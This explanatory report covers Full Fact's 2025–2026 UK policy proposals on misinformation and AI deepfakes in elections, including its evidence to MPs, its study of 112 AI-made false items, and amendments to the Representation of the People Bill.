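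Big Brother Watch's *Science Innovation and Tech Committee submission on algorithms and misinformation* (2025) took a human rights approach, citing a United Nations report on disinformation and freedom of expression. The committee's MPs agreed with the civil liberties group and other witnesses that the false communications offence was too vague. Big Brother Watch had also raised concerns about the National Security Online Information Team, a government unit that monitors online falsehoods, and the MPs recommended putting the unit on a statutory footing under parliamentary oversight. The MPs wrote that neither government nor companies should be "arbiters of truth", a phrase the Free Speech Union had also used.

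Full Fact tried to meet such objections in its draft. Under section 34B(4), the duty concerns a platform's systems and does not require it to judge whether individual posts are legal or accurate. Companies would also have to give due regard to freedom of expression. For the draft itself, this is a good answer to the charge that Full Fact wants platforms to rule on what is true. It does not defend the committee's demotion plan, which Full Fact had welcomed, because that plan depends on verdicts about particular claims.

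The draft would still leave difficult judgements to companies and Ofcom. It does not define "civic discourse", so a company would have to decide what damages it before reducing the risk. Ofcom could identify the "trusted sources" that platforms might make more visible during an election. Section 34B(4) does not forbid a company from suppressing posts if that is the cheapest way to comply. In 2021 Moy criticised the idea of a broad duty of care that would leave democratic choices to a regulator, and Full Fact's own proposal carries some of that risk. Ministers would need the approval of both Houses of Parliament to define the risks more precisely, but Ofcom would write the codes on how to reduce them.

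## What did Full Fact tell MPs about AI and elections in 2026, and what came of it?

Full Fact told MPs in 2026 that AI fakes had not decided the last general election but were leaving voters unsure what to believe. It asked them to amend the Representation of the People Bill to also cover AI-made campaign material, political adverts and attempts to disrupt elections. The bill was still before the House of Lords at the start of December, and it is unconfirmed whether it included any of Full Fact's amendments by then. Ministers had just refused to ban deepfakes of politicians, but such a ban would have gone further than Full Fact had asked.

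Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, gave evidence to the public bill committee in March. In April the charity sent written evidence (MEL 240) to the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee's inquiry on modernising elections, and on 19 May Phoebe Arnold answered that committee's questions. The think tank Demos asked for most of the same things. Their agreement carries less weight than agreement between unconnected organisations would, because Azzurra Moores, who spoke for Demos at both hearings, had been Full Fact's policy lead the previous autumn, and both organisations had helped MPs to table amendments.

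Samantha Dixon, the minister in charge of the bill, had already told the Commons that misinformation needed to be addressed "more forcefully". According to Full Fact (2026), Morris urged the bill committee to plan for what AI would be able to do by 2029, because the technology was "in a different league" even compared with 2024. Moores added that much of what they wanted had not been in scope when officials drafted the bill.

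### What happened in 2024

Full Fact's staff had spent more than 450 hours monitoring the 2024 election campaign, and its AI tools had processed 136 million words from about 143,000 articles, transcripts and social media posts. Full Fact concluded that sophisticated deepfakes had not defined the campaign, although 70% of MPs in a YouGov survey before the election had worried that AI would increase the spread of false information. It concluded that traditional political spin had mattered more, as had false stories that spread on social media and that politicians then repeated. It cited research by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of the Alan Turing Institute, which found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation and no conclusive evidence that they had affected results.

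One widely shared audio clip supposedly caught Keir Starmer saying he hated Liverpool. One post of it had more than 400,000 views by 1 July 2024. Full Fact found nothing to suggest the clip was real, but could not tell whether it came from AI, clever editing or a skilled impersonator.

A misleading clip of Rachel Reeves was made without AI. It showed her silent for several seconds after a question about the public finances, and people shared it with captions implying that she had no answer. The full footage showed that a technical fault had delayed the question reaching her. Full Fact called material like this a cheapfake and thought it had been effective in misleading voters. Some social media users also thought that a real candidate, Reform UK's Mark Matlock, might not exist because he looked AI-generated in his leaflet photograph.

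Full Fact argued that AI had become more important since then. It suspected AI involvement in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. These figures cover only two months and depend partly on what its staff chose to check, but the trend seems to have continued. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), published in October 2026, reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks.

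### Votes and trust

Full Fact did not claim that AI fakes had changed election results in Britain, and there is little evidence that they have. It thought any single fake was unlikely to sway significant numbers of voters. Sam Stockwell, who had worked on the research into the 2024 campaign, told the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee that only about 6% of voters polled could recall seeing a specific political deepfake during the campaign.

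Lewis Cocking, a Conservative MP, complained that examples from 2024 were out of date. Stockwell had newer figures from the Electoral Commission, which had run a deepfake detection pilot during the May 2026 elections. It analysed 900,000 posts and found ten that caused concern. Stockwell considered such cases rare but very risky, because they could mislead people about how to vote or expose a candidate to threats. Full Fact also cited an AI-generated video that showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's presidential race days before the 2025 vote, which she won.

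Full Fact relied more on the argument about trust. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports a YouGov poll for the charity in which 48% of people said political misinformation had affected their trust in institutions. Only 3% found it very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine or AI-generated. Arnold told MPs that 33% of people said misinformation had affected their likelihood of voting. She also said 80% were "very concerned" about it, whereas Gulf Today reports that 80% were concerned.

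These polls are weak evidence about AI. The questions on trust and voting covered political misinformation of every kind, and people are poor judges of what has influenced them. Arnold's figure also doesn't show whether misinformation made people more or less likely to vote. Trust in politicians was already low before most of the AI fakes Full Fact described. In its evidence to the bill committee, Full Fact cited an Ipsos poll from December 2023 in which that trust was at its lowest for 40 years.

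The evidence of confusion is better because it concerns AI directly. Ofcom found in 2024 that 46% of people were unsure whether they had seen a deepfake about the election. Stockwell had read comments from users who still doubted what they had seen after someone had exposed a fake. Full Fact warned that politicians could exploit this confusion by dismissing genuine recordings as AI-generated. On this evidence, AI is more likely to have harmed trust than changed election results, but neither Full Fact nor Stockwell could say how much of the public's distrust AI had caused. Frequent warnings about deepfakes may also add to that distrust.

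### The study of 112 items

In *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, an October 2026 study with the University of Westminster, Full Fact tried to assess harm more systematically. The study covers 112 pieces of false or misleading content, including videos, fabricated audio, altered images and false statements by chatbots. People in Britain saw this content tens of millions of times in total between January 2025 and March 2026. The AISI Challenge Fund supported the project.

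The researchers used a model from an earlier four-year project. They assessed whether each item gave people a substantively false understanding or was only narrowly inaccurate, and found that 94 items (83.9%) were substantively false or misleading. They also judged whether each item could cause or contribute to harm, either by itself or through repeated exposure to similar claims. The model groups possible harms into eight fields, including violent unrest, abuse, fraud, damage to health and changes in political attitudes.

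By this standard, 46 items (41.1%) had substantive potential for harm, and the other 66 had little or none. Of the possible harms the researchers identified, 39 could affect a large part of society, compared with ten that could affect members of a particular group, such as Muslims, Jews or trans people.

The study supports Full Fact's claim that AI falsehoods can do damage without changing an election's result, but it assessed potential harm, which is much easier to find than actual harm. The researchers described the 112 items as a snapshot, so the 41% figure can't be taken as the share of all AI-made misinformation that is dangerous. Their statement that more than four in five items gave the public further reason to distrust information is a judgement about the content, not a measurement of anyone's trust. Their opening claim, that more people in Britain are seeing AI falsehoods than ever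 before, is probably right, but a sample from a single 15-month period can't establish it.

### Labels for AI-made campaign material

Emily Darlington of Labour tabled Full Fact's labelling proposal as NC10, and Lisa Smart of the Liberal Democrats tabled it as NC18. The version Full Fact described to the bill committee would require certain campaigners to label any material in which they had manipulated a political figure's voice or image. The label would name the promoter and the person and party behind the material, and campaigners who left it out would face civil penalties. James Cleverly had told the Commons that the Conservatives would support "sensible, proportionate measures" to label AI-generated political material, so the idea had some backing in all three parties.

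The rule would work best on campaigners who are easy to identify. Marianna Spring of the BBC told MPs that she had traced many of the AI videos circulating around the 2026 local elections to people in Sri Lanka, Vietnam and the Maldives, some of whom only wanted clicks. A British labelling rule would have little effect on them. It is also unclear whether the rule would have applied to the Reeves clip, which misled people by leaving out the context.

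Full Fact also wanted ministers to clarify section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983, which makes it an offence to publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's character or conduct to affect the election result. In a briefing on deepfakes, Full Fact pointed out that Parliament wrote the section in an era of printed leaflets, and that it was unclear whether a fabricated video counted as a statement. Moores called this a deliberately narrow request, because regulating deepfakes properly would need a much bigger law than an elections bill.

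The government came closest to agreeing with Full Fact on this point. On 5 March 2026, in its response to the Speaker's Conference, it promised to clarify section 106 so that it covered new technologies. Full Fact can't claim much credit, since the Electoral Commission had asked for the same change in April 2025 and the Speaker's Conference had recommended a review of the offence the following month.

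### A library of adverts, and rules on honesty

NC24, which Darlington tabled, would create a public library of paid political adverts. Large platforms and search engines would have to supply each advert within 72 hours of publication, with its cost, who paid for it, its intended audience and how the advertiser targeted them. Ofcom would run the library, and the National Archives would keep the material permanently.

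Facebook's voluntary advert library already shows how useful this can be. Days before the 2024 election, the Conservatives ran adverts saying Labour would bring in a "national ULEZ", a countrywide version of London's charge on polluting vehicles. Full Fact found no specific evidence of such a plan, and a search of Facebook's library suggested the party might have posted more than 800 versions of the advert. But platforms' libraries are inconsistent, and some companies delete old adverts after a fixed period.

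The main objection is that companies may stop selling political adverts. Some did so in Canada and the EU when the law required them to publish this information. Andrew Lewin, a Labour MP, told the May hearing that he found small local adverts useful, for instance to promote a petition for a new GP surgery. Arnold agreed that losing them would favour politicians with large online followings and might push others towards more extreme posts. She suggested designing the library with the companies, penalising those that pulled out, or making participation a condition of selling any advertising in Britain. The last option might well work, but it would threaten a company's entire British advertising business over a small part of it.

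Justin Madders, a Labour MP, tabled new clauses NC61 to NC64 on the content of adverts. No independent body can rule on the accuracy of political adverts that are not broadcast. The advertising industry removed these adverts from the Advertising Standards Authority's remit after the 1997 election, and the Electoral Commission later concluded that the authority should not regulate them. Full Fact proposed a compulsory code with minimum standards of honesty, accuracy and transparency, including on the use of AI. A committee of experts from five regulators, with an independent chair, would rule on complaints quickly during campaigns.

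This is very different from Moy's view in 2021 that the law should rarely punish a statement merely for being false. The committee's job would also be hard. The "national ULEZ" advert, for example, predicted what an opponent would do, and a ruling against it days before the vote would itself have become an election issue. Ministers had promised in 2025 to consult the parties on a code of conduct for campaigns, but left the code out of the bill. A voluntary code might not achieve much, since only four parties signed Full Fact's pledge to campaign honestly in 2024, and Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats were not among them.

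### Investigations and public warnings

The Electoral Commission can't compel a platform to give it information unless it has opened a formal investigation. NC25, another of Darlington's clauses, would remove that restriction, letting the Commission look into automated accounts or foreign-funded adverts during a campaign. The Information Commissioner's Office already has a similar power. The bill as introduced would increase the fines the Commission can impose and let it share information with other regulators and the police, but Full Fact thought these changes would be less useful if the Commission couldn't get the information in the first place.

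Moores told MPs that the Commission had asked X to remove an account that was spreading a lot of false information about elections. X refused because the account had not broken its rules. NC25 would not have changed that, because it contains no power to order removals.

Darlington's NC26 would set up a public protocol for serious incidents, such as a coordinated foreign operation or AI fakes spreading rapidly in the last days of a campaign. Parliament would decide in advance who could warn voters and how serious an incident had to be, and ministers would not make the decision. Full Fact had been asking for such a protocol since 2022, using Canada's as its model. In January 2025 a minister said there were no plans for one because the government had its own processes, which it has not published.

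Morris told the bill committee that officials were doing this work "in the shadows", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. Arnold's evidence for the complaint was that Full Fact had sent freedom of information requests to two departments, asking which bodies had authority to make decisions, and both had refused to confirm or deny anything. When the chair asked whether Britain needed a separate public body to deal with disinformation, Arnold said yes.

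She also said she did not think Canada had ever used its protocol. She believed its existence helped restore public trust, but gave no evidence of this. Officials would face a difficult choice in a real crisis, because a public warning two days before polling could affect the vote as much as the fake.

### From the committee to the Lords

It is unconfirmed whether the bill committee voted on these new clauses or their sponsors withdrew them. Nor is it confirmed whether the Modernising Elections inquiry has published a report, so what it adopted from Full Fact's evidence is unknown. The MPs at the May hearing were sympathetic, though Cocking told the witnesses that none of their solutions was radical enough. Moores replied that amending existing law was quicker and that bigger changes carried serious risks to free speech.

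The chair, Florence Eshalomi, admitted at the same hearing that a deepfake had fooled her until her staff corrected her. By September she was minister for democracy and was taking the bill through the Commons. Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) records that on 2 September she proposed a ban on donations to parties in cryptoassets. The government was therefore still willing to add measures at a late stage.

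The bill then went to the Lords, where it passed its first debate on 14 September, as The Cambridge Town Owl's *The Representation of the People Bill* (2026) reports. In late November the Electoral Commission was still calling for a stronger bill, according to Kambo's *Loose ends* (2026), an article for the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption. Some peers wanted a different approach from Full Fact's. UK Parliament's *Amendment 223 to Representation of the People Bill* sets out Lord Doyle's proposal to extend the ban on political adverts on television and radio to online video and audio services. Full Fact wanted voters to be able to inspect such adverts, and Arnold had warned MPs about what might happen if the adverts disappeared.

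On 30 November several peers called for a ban on AI-generated fakes of politicians and candidates. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that the government refused because there was no "reliable" way of telling what was real online. Full Fact's experience gives some support to that reason. Its professional fact checkers could not work out where the Starmer clip came from, and a criminal court might struggle too.

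That argument is weaker against what Full Fact had proposed. Under section 106, a prosecutor would have to prove that a statement about a candidate was false, but not that someone had used AI to make it. Labelling relies on campaigners, who know how they made their own material, although a regulator would still need proof against anyone who lied about it.

Baroness Hazarika, a Labour peer, reminded the House of a fake video from October 2025 that showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK. Freeman reported it to the police, who said it did not meet the legal test for a crime. Full Fact had used the same case in its briefing on deepfakes. But clarifying section 106 would probably not have helped Freeman, because the offence protects candidates at an election, and he was a sitting MP with no general election under way when the video appeared.
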